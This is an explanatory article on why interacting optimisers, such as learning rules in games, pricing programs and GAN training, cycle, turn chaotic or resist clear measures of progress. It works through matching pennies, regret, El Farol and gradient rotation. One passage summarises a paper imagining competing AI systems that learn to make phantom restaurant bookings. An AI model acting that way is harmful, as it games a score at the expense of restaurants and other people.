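# Optimising algorithms that adapt to one another: why their joint behaviour is hard to predict

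## What changes when an algorithm's objective depends on other algorithms?

An optimiser is an algorithm that repeatedly changes its own behaviour to raise a score or lower a loss. The procedure that trains a neural network is one, and so is a program that tries out prices for an online shop and keeps the ones that earn more. When several optimisers share an environment, the score of each can depend on what the others do, and every improvement by one changes the problem the others face. Their joint behaviour is how all of them change over time as they interact. Most of the tools for studying it come from two older fields: game theory, the mathematics of choices whose payoffs depend on other people's choices, and the theory of dynamical systems, the study of how a state changes over time under a given rule.

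Such settings are common. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) lists programs that set retail prices, bid for advertising space and place orders in supply chains. Machine-learning researchers also create such settings on purpose. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, one neural network is trained to produce fake images that a second network can't tell from real ones, while the second is trained to tell them apart.

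When an optimiser works alone, its loss shows its progress. Suppose the loss is w², where w is a single adjustable number, and the optimiser uses gradient descent, which moves w a little way downhill at every step. If each step subtracts a tenth of the slope, w shrinks by a fifth each time, and from w = 1 the loss runs 1, 0.64, 0.41, 0.26 and so on towards zero. Real losses have many dips, and gradient descent may stop in a shallow one, but it does stop. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) describes this convergence to a local minimum as the guarantee on which deep learning rests.

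That guarantee fails when several losses interact. The algorithms may go round in circles, and Letcher and colleagues add that nobody has a general way to measure progress; in a generative adversarial network, for example, the two networks' losses are poor guides to image quality. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) traces both problems to the same cause: a lone optimiser lowers its objective by construction, but several optimisers generally have no single number that they are all lowering.

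In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. This dependence does not always make behaviour hard to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán suggests holding one player's choice fixed and comparing the other's options. If the fixed player cooperates, the other gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting; if the fixed player defects, the other gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff either way, so a learning algorithm can find this choice without modelling its opponent. When both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated, but this outcome is easy to predict. The hard cases are games in which the better choice depends on what the other player does.

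### Matching pennies by hand

Matching pennies is the smallest such game with no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of moves, one player would do better by switching. Players A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | A +1, B −1 | A −1, B +1 |
| **A shows tails** | A −1, B +1 | A +1, B −1 |

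This is a zero-sum game, since one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A best response is the choice that pays most, given what the others are doing now. Let the two players take turns switching to their best responses, starting with both coins on heads:

1. The coins match and B is losing, so B switches to tails.
2. The coins differ and A is losing, so A switches to tails.
3. The coins match again, on tails this time, and B switches back to heads.
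4. The coins differ, and A switches back to heads.

Both coins now show heads, as at the start, so the loop repeats. Each switch improved the result for the player who made it. A's results over the loop are +1, −1, +1, −1, which average to zero.

The players must randomise to reach a point where neither gains by changing strategy. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which a player chooses among its moves. Let p be the probability that A shows heads, and q the probability that B does. A then earns an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. So A does best with heads when q is above one half and with tails when q is below it, and averages zero from either when q is exactly one half. B does best with tails when p is above one half and with heads when p is below it.

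A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. This game has exactly one, in which p and q are both one half. If q were above one half, A would show heads every time, but B's best response would then be to show tails every time, making q zero, a contradiction. If q were below one half, A would show tails every time and B's best response would be constant heads, making q one, which is also a contradiction. So q must be one half, and the same argument with the roles exchanged shows that p must be too. At 50/50 each player earns zero whatever it does, so neither gains by changing its strategy.

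But the programs can easily drift away from this equilibrium. While B plays 50/50, moving away from 50/50 doesn't lower A's score, so optimising that score won't bring A back. A program that can only pick definite moves cannot represent the equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán warns that it will repeat the four-step loop for as long as it trains. Its average score over the loop is zero, the same as at equilibrium, so a smoothed graph of the score is flat in both cases. An engineer used to single optimisers would take the flat line to mean that training had finished.

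John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided the players can choose their moves at random. This does not imply that players will reach one. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) observe that people do not win rock-paper-scissors tournaments by playing the equilibrium strategy, which is to choose each move a third of the time. Shoham et al. still expected two players, especially computer programs, to drift towards equilibrium if they repeated the game for long enough. Later proofs about standard learning rules went against that expectation.

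This kind of failure can happen even when the players are not in conflict. In a congestion game, players choose among resources, such as roads, that become worse to use as more players choose them. Take two drivers and two roads, where the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it. If both start on the northern road, each suffers a delay of 2 and sees that the delay on the empty southern road would be 1. Both switch, and both suffer a delay of 2 again. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) uses this back-and-forth to explain how agents with sensible goals can cancel each other's gains.

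Unlike most games, congestion games have a common measure of progress, called the potential, which falls whenever one player alone improves its own position. In the two-road example, the potential is the sum, over both roads, of the delays that the cars would meet if they joined one at a time. It is 1 + 2 = 3 when the drivers share a road and 1 + 1 = 2 when they split up. If only one of two drivers sharing a road moves, the potential falls to 2 and neither can gain by switching again. If both keep switching at once, they always share a road and the potential stays at 3. A potential therefore does not guarantee that players will settle if they move simultaneously and too far.

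### Learning rules and regret

Jumping straight to the best response is a crude example of a learning rule, the formula by which an algorithm updates its strategy from past results. Multiplicative weights is a gentler and much more widely used one. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, found the same idea in algorithms from several fields and gave them a common form. The rule keeps a probability for every move. After each round it multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with what the move paid, or would have paid, and then rescales them all so that they again add up to one:

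```
new p(i) = p(i) · exp(ε · u(i)) / [sum over all moves j of p(j) · exp(ε · u(j))]
```

Here p(i) is the current probability of move i, u(i) is its payoff in the round just played, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose A plays matching pennies at 50/50 with a learning rate of 0.1, and B shows heads, so heads was worth +1 to A and tails −1. The two factors are exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 and exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, so the unscaled values are 0.5525 and 0.4525, and after rescaling A shows heads with probability 0.55. With a learning rate of 1, the same round would have raised that probability to 0.88. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that a small rate makes the algorithm steady but slow to find good moves, while a large one makes it quick but sensitive to noise.

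As its steps shrink, multiplicative weights approaches a continuous process called the replicator dynamics, in which the probability of a move grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average. Mathematicians often prove results for this continuous version first because it is easier to analyse.

The usual test of a learning rule is its regret: how much more the best single fixed move would have earned against the moves the others actually made. In symbols, after T rounds,

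```
regret = [max over moves a of the sum of u_t(a)] − [sum of u_t(a_t)],   t = 1, ..., T
```

where a_t is the move the algorithm made in round t and u_t(a) is what move a would have paid in that round. Researchers call an algorithm no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as play goes on. Multiplicative weights qualifies when its learning rate suits the number of rounds. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives an upper bound on the expected regret per round of 2√(ln k / n), with k moves and n rounds; two moves and 10,000 rounds give less than 0.017. The bound holds against any sequence of payoffs, including one that an enemy picks. Randomising is essential here. An enemy who can work out a deterministic algorithm's next move can make that move pay 0 and every other move pay 1, and then the algorithm earns nothing while some fixed move earns at least half the maximum.

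Regret compares total payoffs, so we can infer little about an algorithm's path from its low regret. In the four-step loop, A shows heads, heads, tails, tails while B shows heads, tails, tails, heads. A's total payoff is zero, the same as it would have earned by always showing heads or always showing tails. A therefore has no regret at the end of each loop, even though it never settles.

### Settling, cycling and chaos

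Once every player has a learning rule, the players together form a dynamical system. Its state is the list of everyone's current strategies, plus anything else the rules keep in memory, and the rules determine the next state from the current one. Three kinds of long-run behaviour matter most.

A fixed point is a state that the rules leave unchanged. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, multiplicative weights can never raise a move's probability from zero, so two players who both show heads with certainty will keep doing so, although B would gain by switching. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the system approaches and then repeats. Chaos is deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range forecasts fail. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, place cycles between fixed points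 and chaos, as behaviour that never settles but that an observer can still interpret.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains that a system that moves smoothly can be chaotic only if it has three or more dimensions. The number of dimensions is how many numbers it takes to describe the system's state. Algorithms that update in separate steps can be chaotic with fewer. Palaiopanos and colleagues found chaos for two players with two moves each, in a case so symmetrical that a single number describes the state.

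Instability and unpredictability are easy to confuse, but they are different problems. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) uses the weather to distinguish them. The weather is unstable in that it changes from day to day. It is unpredictable because a small error in today's measurements grows into a large error in the forecast. The best-response loop in matching pennies is unstable but perfectly predictable. If both coins start on heads, the system is in the same state after 1,001 switches as it was after one.

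A standard measure of unpredictability is the Lyapunov time, roughly how long a small error takes to double. If it is ten rounds, an error of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole system after about twenty doublings, or 200 rounds. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only ten doublings, or 100 rounds, before this happens. Better data therefore helps little in predicting a chaotic system, though it may help a great deal if the system follows a limit cycle. Cheung and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate is chaotic in this sense even in matching pennies, if one tracks each move's accumulated payoffs.

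### Adaptation, hidden rules and speed

Three difficulties recur in real systems, and they are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies.

The most basic change is that the other algorithms also adapt. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, call each player's optimisation problem a moving target. The player causes some of this movement, as a small game from Shoham and colleagues shows. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

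| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player more than Up in either column. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, an opponent that adapts will settle on Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the opponent moves to Right, and the row player gets 3. Up is therefore better in the long run because it changes what the opponent does. An algorithm that treats its surroundings as fixed cannot take this effect into account.

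In matching pennies, best-response play never settles even though everything is public. In markets, hidden information is a separate problem. Bichler and colleagues note that a program does not know its rivals' costs or values, and that a seller typically observes only the profit at the price it actually charged. Outsiders can also struggle to explain what happened in a market. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, official investigators of a sudden price swing in United States government bonds in October 2014 had data on individual participants and still found no clear single cause.

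Neither adaptation nor secrecy requires speed, but speed removes the chance to intervene. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* describes jumps of at least 0.8% in the price of single shares that are over in under 1.5 seconds, before a person watching could respond. However, fast events don't always come from interaction between algorithms. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) studied price jumps that took only milliseconds and found that in at least 60% of them a single order accounted for the largest part of the move. A loop of algorithms reacting to one another is not the obvious explanation for those jumps.

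## When does optimising stop having a clear meaning?

For a lone optimiser, "better" means that the score went up while everything else stayed the same. When other optimisers are adapting too, everything else rarely stays the same, so a rising score may mean very little. This can happen for four reasons. Forecasts can change the events they were supposed to predict. A group of optimisers may have no goal of its own, even though each member has one. An algorithm can keep beating its latest rival without getting better in general. Regret, the usual measure of a learning rule, leaves out how other optimisers would have reacted to different play.

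### Forecasts that defeat themselves

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a problem named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, without consulting one another and knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more.

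Suppose all 100 people use the same forecast. If it is below 60, say 35, everyone goes to the bar, and if it is above 60, say 76, nobody does, so the forecast is wrong either way. A forecast of exactly 60 leaves everyone undecided, and is right only if exactly 60 of them happen to go. A better forecasting model loses its advantage once everyone adopts it.

Arthur simulated what happens when people use different forecasts. He wrote several dozen simple predictors and gave each person a few at random. Every week, each person acted on whichever of their predictors had been most accurate so far. If the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, someone using "the same as last week" expected 35 and went, while someone using "the same as five weeks ago" expected 76 and stayed at home. Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, about 40% of the predictors in use forecast attendance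 above 60 and the rest forecast attendance below it, but the set of predictors in use kept changing throughout the simulation.

Arthur's explanation is that errors correct themselves. If 70% of the predictors in use forecast attendance above 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then have the best record, and the people who switched to them would start going again. He thought this argument hard to make mathematically exact. He also expected cleverer forecasters to behave similarly, but did not test this. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang later simplified the problem into the Minority Game, as Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem*.

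So the average is easy to forecast here, but individual progress loses its meaning. Everyone optimises in a clear sense, by using the predictor with the best record, yet nobody gets closer to the correct model, because there isn't one. A shared forecast can stay correct even if everyone believes it, provided it is about probabilities. For example, if each person went with probability 0.6, they could all correctly forecast that attendance would average 60 and usually fall within about five of that.

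Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, build a more general argument on reactions of this kind. They ask the reader to imagine competing AI systems that reserve restaurant tables and learn to make phantom bookings. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants. Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation self-undermining when a step that raises the score in training lowers it in use:

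```
∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0
```

J_train is the average reward on historical data, J_deploy is the average reward once the others have responded, and ∇ marks the direction in which each rises fastest. A negative product means the two directions conflict. Suppose a program makes a few more phantom bookings, which would gain it 2 seats if the restaurants didn't respond, but their response loses it 3. Its training score goes up by 2 and its real result goes down by 1.

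Trivedi and colleagues prove that this must happen if the others' best responses change smoothly, hurt the program and are strong enough. Those conditions nearly assume the conclusion, so the proof shows how this can happen but not how common it is. Responses can also help, as when one driver reliably takes the northern road and the other responds by taking the southern one, which suits them both. The claim that more capable systems will provoke stronger reactions also rests on argument rather than measurement.

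Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a capable system could simply predict the reactions of others. Past data cannot contain the response to a system that did not exist yet, others may respond to the prediction itself, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. El Farol supports the second reason, but it also shows that an average can stay predictable when individual behaviour does not.

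### Goals that belong to the parts but not to the whole

People often speak of a market or a population of algorithms as if it were optimising something. One way to make this precise is to look for a number, calculated from everyone's current strategies, that rises with every change the players make. Best-response play in matching pennies has no such number. The loop returns to its starting point after four switches, so a number that rose at every switch would have to be higher at the end than at the start, although the state is the same. (When learning rules move smoothly, the obstacle is a rotating part in the players' combined gradients.)

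Even when such a number exists, it may not measure anything anyone wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is the number of players who defect, which rises whenever a player improves its own payoff. But when both players go from cooperating to defecting, their total payoff falls from 6 to 2.

Congestion games are the best case for saying that the whole system optimises, because drivers who move one at a time always lower the potential. But an equilibrium need not be a minimum of the potential. Suppose each of the two drivers picks a road by tossing a fair coin. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If one driver now adds x to its probability of going north and the other adds y, the average potential becomes 2.5 + 2xy. It falls if x and y have opposite signs and rises if they have the same sign, so the equilibrium is a saddle, like a mountain pass. Piliouras, Gemp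 and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that mixed equilibria in games with a potential are saddles in all but exceptional cases. In the coin-tossing equilibrium, each driver has an average delay of 1.5, although each would have a delay of 1 if they took different roads. A driver could guarantee an average of 1.5 even if the other were trying to delay it.

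Mixed equilibria also reveal little about what the players want. At such an equilibrium, every move a player uses gives it the same expected payoff, and this remains true if all its payoffs change sign. In matching pennies, 50/50 would therefore remain an equilibrium if player A were trying to lose, and an observer who saw only equilibrium play could not tell whether A was trying to win or lose. Piliouras and colleagues show that for two players with three moves each, a typical mixed equilibrium is shared by at least 64 games with genuinely different incentives.

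Researchers can also judge the whole system by a goal of their own choosing. A common measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In congestion games where each resource's cost is ax + b, with x the number of users and neither a nor b negative, this ratio is at most 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues object that adding a constant to the costs changes the ratio. For example, a fixed charge that raises the two totals from 4 and 2 to 14 and 12 lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.17, though it gives nobody a reason to behave differently. The 5/2 limit also excludes some ordinary costs. A machine that takes one second for its first job and two for each later one has a cost of 2x − 1 for x jobs, and no limit holds once b can be negative. The ratio is still meaningful for that machine if the costs are real seconds.

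Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, suggest giving up the search for a goal and defining a game's meaning by how the players' strategies move. They count a state as an outcome if the players keep coming back to it, even after small disturbances. They compare matching pennies with a coordination game that is equivalent to the drivers' choice of roads. Both games have a mixed equilibrium at 50/50, but under the replicator dynamics the players reach it only if they start there. The pennies players circle around it forever, so every state counts as an outcome. The drivers end up on separate roads, so only the two ways of splitting up count.

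Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that any dynamical system of this kind has a function that keeps falling until the system reaches its recurring states, and is constant within each connected set of them. Papadimitriou and Piliouras remark that in this sense every game has a potential. But this function doesn't always provide a common goal. In matching pennies, all the states recur and belong to one connected set, so the function is the same everywhere and can't measure progress.

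*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) makes the proposal calculable by treating a game as a map from the players' starting strategies to the probabilities of its long-run outcomes under a given learning rule. If both drivers start on the northern road, either is equally likely to move first, so each way of splitting up has a probability of one half. These probabilities do not show whether any of the players is doing well.

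### When "better" goes in circles

Suppose a programmer trains a series of rock-paper-scissors players, each to beat the one before. The first always plays rock, the second paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. The fourth player is identical to the first, even though the training log appears to show steady improvement because each new player always beats its predecessor. Researchers who evolve competing programs call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

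The programmer could test all the champions against a fixed panel of opponents, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If the panel has one player of each kind, every champion scores zero. If it has two rocks, one paper and one scissors, paper comes first with +1 and scissors last with −1. A fixed panel gives a stable ranking, but that ranking depends on the mix of players in the panel.

A worst-case score avoids this problem by rating a strategy on the lowest average payoff that any opponent could hold it to. Always playing rock then scores −1, and playing each move a third of the time scores 0, which is the best possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least that the other can hold it to. Optimising therefore keeps an exact meaning in such games, which is raising the guaranteed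 payoff. Shoham and colleagues point out that algorithms with low regret against every opponent also earn at least the highest guaranteed payoff on average in the long run.

The guarantee is less useful when the players' interests partly overlap. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by defecting, but two players who cooperate get 3 each.

Worst-case scoring also lets us say that one training method is better than another. This is surprising because, under the "no free lunch" theorems, any two search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready show in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that this equality does not hold in self-play, where programs train together to produce a champion whose score is its payoff against the most damaging reply.

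Wolpert and Macready's smallest example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of either 1/2 or 1. In training, move 1 has earned 1/2 against one reply, and move 2 has earned 1 against one reply. The worst case for move 1 is therefore 1/2. The worst case for move 2 depends on the reply not yet tried, and averages 3/4 over the remaining possibilities. A method that picks move 2 therefore does better on average than one that picks move 1, without any assumptions about which game is being played. Wolpert and Macready also tried a weaker antagonist that knew only a quarter of the payoffs. The averages rose to 5/8 for move 1 and 7/8 for move 2, but the gap between them stayed the same.

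The way a program searches matters too. In a game with ten moves, ten replies to each, and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a champion chosen without training has an average worst-case payoff of 0.091. With ten training games, Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an average of 0.100 if the program tries one reply to each move, and 0.123 if it tries all ten replies to a single move and switches to another only if the results are poor. Testing one move fully works better because the program can't be sure of a move's worst case until it has tried every reply.

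These advantages require a champion and a final test. Wolpert and Macready found that the equality holds again in coevolution as biologists usually describe it, where populations keep adapting to one another and no champion emerges. A market in which pricing programs keep adjusting seems closer to this case. Some pricing programs can still be better than others, because real markets are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible problems, but any claim that one is better has to rest on facts about the particular market.

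### What regret leaves out

Regret holds the other players' moves fixed, but players who were reacting to the algorithm would have moved differently if it had.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. A program that always defects against it for 100 rounds earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Against that same sequence of moves, constant cooperation would have earned only 3, so the program has zero regret. But if the program had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have done so too, and the program would have earned 300.

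Policy regret takes this into account. It is how much more the best alternative would have earned if the others had reacted to that alternative instead. Here the alternatives are the two constant strategies:

| Play against tit-for-tat | Earned | Best fixed move against the same replies | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

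By the usual measure, regret, the program that earned 104 played perfectly and the one that earned 300 played badly. Against any opponent, each time a player cooperates it gets 3 instead of 5, or 0 instead of 1, which adds at least 1 to its regret compared with constant defection. Its regret per round can therefore shrink to zero only if it almost stops cooperating. Shoham and colleagues object to the regret criterion because it rules out teaching an opponent to cooperate. Ordinary regret is still the right measure when the others don't react, for example when a player meets a new stranger in every round.

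Low regret does not even rule out moves that are plainly bad. A move is strictly dominated if some other move pays more whatever the others do. In this example, the minus versions are dominated because each always pays 1 less than the original:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 |
| **A-minus** | 9 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 |
| **B-minus** | −1 | 9 |

Suppose the opponent alternates between left and right, and the player has learned to answer left with A-minus and right with B-minus. It earns 9 in every round. Repeating either of the best single moves, A or B, would have averaged 5, so the player has no regret, even though every move it made was dominated.

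Piliouras and colleagues prove that this can happen to all the players at once, in every round, while their regret per round shrinks as fast as 1/T over T rounds. It can happen even in congestion games with linear costs. However, they chose the algorithms to produce this result, and multiplicative weights would not behave this way. With a learning rate of 0.1, it shrinks the probability of A-minus relative to A by a factor of exp(−0.1) each round, so after 100 rounds the ratio is about 22,000 times smaller. The theorem therefore shows that low regret is weak evidence of sensible play, but it does not show that common learning rules lead to foolish play.

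A stricter measure, swap regret, does detect the dominated moves. It measures how much the player would have gained by replacing each move, every time it was used, with whichever move would have done best in its place. Replacing A-minus with A and B-minus with B would have gained the player 1 per round. But Piliouras and colleagues prove that play can be chaotic even when swap regret is low. They constructed a game for six players with two moves each, in which the replicator dynamics are chaotic even though swap regret per round falls as 1/T and each player's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

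This chaos is fragile in one respect. It occurs only if the players form two groups of three that start in exactly matching states, which a random starting point would almost never satisfy. In simulations, a tiny mismatch threw the system into one of several different cycles, and starting points that were almost identical led to different cycles. The final behaviour was therefore still hard to forecast, though for a different reason. (The same paper also reports chaos in congestion games with very large populations.)

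Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee that it will minimise policy regret. They use a closely related measure, adaptive regret, which compares long-run average payoffs. A learner, Alice, repeatedly plays with a partner, Bob. Both choose from the same N options, and Alice gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Bob is always forgiving, meaning that if Alice settles on an option for good, her long-run average payoff doesn't depend on anything she did earlier.

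It is hard to know how long to try each option. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play, a standard learning rule that chooses the best response to the record of Alice's past moves. If Alice has chosen the first of two options for 1,000 rounds, she must choose the second for more than 1,000 rounds before Bob follows her. After a trial of 500 rounds, the second option would seem worthless, although it is just as good in the long run.

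Loftin and Oliehoek prove that this problem can arise whatever algorithm Alice uses. If her algorithm eventually stops exploring, Bob can choose at random until she has probably settled, and from then on match her only on an option that she was unlikely to settle on. If it never stops exploring, Bob can work out when she will probably give up on her current option, and choose at random until just after that. Alice then nearly always sees random behaviour, although Bob would have matched her for ever if she had waited. For algorithms that may do either, Bob can combine the two strategies. With three options, he can force an average shortfall of close to 0.06 per round on any algorithm, and this approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

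Bob would be an unusual partner in practice, because he designs his behaviour to frustrate Alice's particular algorithm. If chance determines whether Alice ever stops exploring, his strategy may require a prediction that no computer could make. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable partner who forgives. They suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. For example, Bob might use the simplest strategy that is best given his beliefs about Alice. The theorem shows that some assumption about the partner is necessary, but it doesn't rule out quite weak ones.

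### A test for the word

Much of this confusion arises because researchers want different things from the same algorithms. Shoham and colleagues identified five aims in research on multi-agent learning. Some researchers use learning to calculate an equilibrium, and some want to describe how people or animals learn. Others ask which learning rules are best responses to one another. Engineers may want to coordinate machines that share a goal, or to build a program that earns as much as possible from a particular kind of opponent. An algorithm that never settles fails if the aim was to calculate an equilibrium, but it may be very good at earning money. Shoham and colleagues complained that authors often proved that some arbitrary rule converged to equilibrium without stating their aim or explaining why the result mattered.

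Shoham and Powers proposed a three-part standard for programs meant to earn as much as possible. Such a program should do almost as well as possible against a named class of opponents, get at least about its guaranteed payoff against all others, and perform well against copies of itself. The standard works because it defines in advance the opponents and what counts as success against them.

We can say that an algorithm is optimising, and draw conclusions about how well it will do, if we can score each strategy it might use, taking into account how the other algorithms would respond, and if its changes tend to raise that score. For the whole system to be optimising, there must be a score for all the strategies together that rises as the algorithms adapt.

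Whether a program is optimising can depend on how its score is defined. Constant defection against tit-for-tat is optimal if the score holds tit-for-tat's moves fixed, but not if it includes tit-for-tat's reactions. In matching pennies, a program that follows the best-response loop raises its payoff against the opponent's latest move each time it switches. But it isn't optimising its guaranteed payoff, which stays at −1 because the program always plays a definite move. Someone who says that a pricing program maximises profit should therefore be able to say how they assume its rivals will respond. If they can't, the claim is only about profit against the rivals' past behaviour.

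## Why do learning rules circle one another instead of settling?

In matching pennies, best-response algorithms loop by jumping from one definite move to another, but algorithms that adjust gradually can circle too. In the smallest example, one player controls a number x and wants to lower the product xy, while another controls y and wants to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, because if either number is not zero, the player who controls the other can gain by changing it.

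Both players take gradient steps of size h. Raising x a little changes xy by y times as much, so the first player subtracts hy from x. By the same reasoning, the second player adds hx to y:

```
new x = x − h·y
new y = y + h·x
```

With h = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, y = 0, the next three points are (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). While x is positive, y keeps rising, and the larger y gets, the faster x falls. When x reaches zero, y is about 1.1, so x keeps falling below zero. Neither player's number settles at zero, because each gets there only when the other is furthest from it.

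The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

```
(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = x² − 2hxy + h²y² + y² + 2hxy + h²x²
                      = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)
```

The two terms in 2hxy cancel, leaving a larger squared distance than before, whatever the position. With h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. Starting from a distance of 1, it reaches 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 after 100 steps, which makes the distance about 1.64. One lap takes about 63 steps. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this example to explain why such training oscillates.

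Smaller steps slow the outward drift. With h = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to travel as far round, and they end at a distance of only 1.05. In the limit of continuous time, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0. The path is then the circle x = cos t, y = sin t. So the players circle because of the game itself, but they drift outward because each finite step follows a straight line that leaves the circle.

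The order of moves matters too. If the second player waits to see the new x before moving, x² + y² − hxy stays constant. The players then circle an ellipse forever, and with h = 0.1 their distance from the origin stays between 0.98 and 1.03. Piliouras and Wang (2021), in *Constants of Motion*, found a similar constant for players who share a goal and take turns. They argue that such constants limit chaos. One common definition of chaos requires pairs of paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate, and two paths can't do this if a continuous quantity keeps a different value on each.

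### The rotating part of the gradient

A lone optimiser that takes tiny steps can't circle, because its loss keeps falling. Several optimisers can, because together they may follow slopes that don't belong to any single function, as *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) explains. Here one player controls x and has the loss xy, while the other controls y and has the loss −xy. The slope of each player's loss with respect to its own number is y for the first and −x for the second. If these were the slopes of a single function, the rate at which the first changes with y would have to equal the rate at which the second changes with x. These rates are 1 and −1, so no such function exists.

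For a larger game, Balduzzi and colleagues collect all these rates of change in a matrix M and split it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

```
S = (M + Mᵀ)/2,   A = (M − Mᵀ)/2
```

If A is zero everywhere, the game has a potential, and the players' separate gradient steps amount to descent on one function. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the function that gives the energy of a mechanical system. Half the squared length of the combined gradient then stays constant in continuous time, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. In the xy example this constant is (x² + y²)/2, so the path is a circle.

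Most games mix the two parts. Suppose the first player also incurs a penalty of 0.05x² and the second a penalty of 0.05y². These penalties act like friction. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − 0.1h)² + h². With h = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901 and the players spiral inwards, but with h = 0.3 it is 1.03 and they spiral outwards. They spiral inwards only if h is below about 0.2. If the penalties were ten times smaller, h would have to be below about 0.02. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that rotation can force learning rates so low that training becomes impractically slow.

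Rotation comes from the way each player's slope depends on the other's position, and conflict alone does not cause it. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a zero-sum game in which the player who controls x loses x² + y² and the player who controls y gains it. Neither player's best choice depends on the other's, and the combined gradient is that of the single function x² − y², so the players do not circle.

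Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, which adds a correction calculated from A. In the xy example, the correction pulls both players straight towards the equilibrium. Each player needs the other's gradient to calculate it. A programmer who trains both networks has both gradients, but rival companies are unlikely to share theirs.

### Play that keeps returning

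Strategies in ordinary games are probabilities, so they can't spiral outwards without limit. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies these games in continuous time, with players who use a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. These rules, which include multiplicative weights, favour the moves that have done best so far, with a penalty for relying too heavily on any of them. The paper proves that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every move, play from almost every starting point comes back arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

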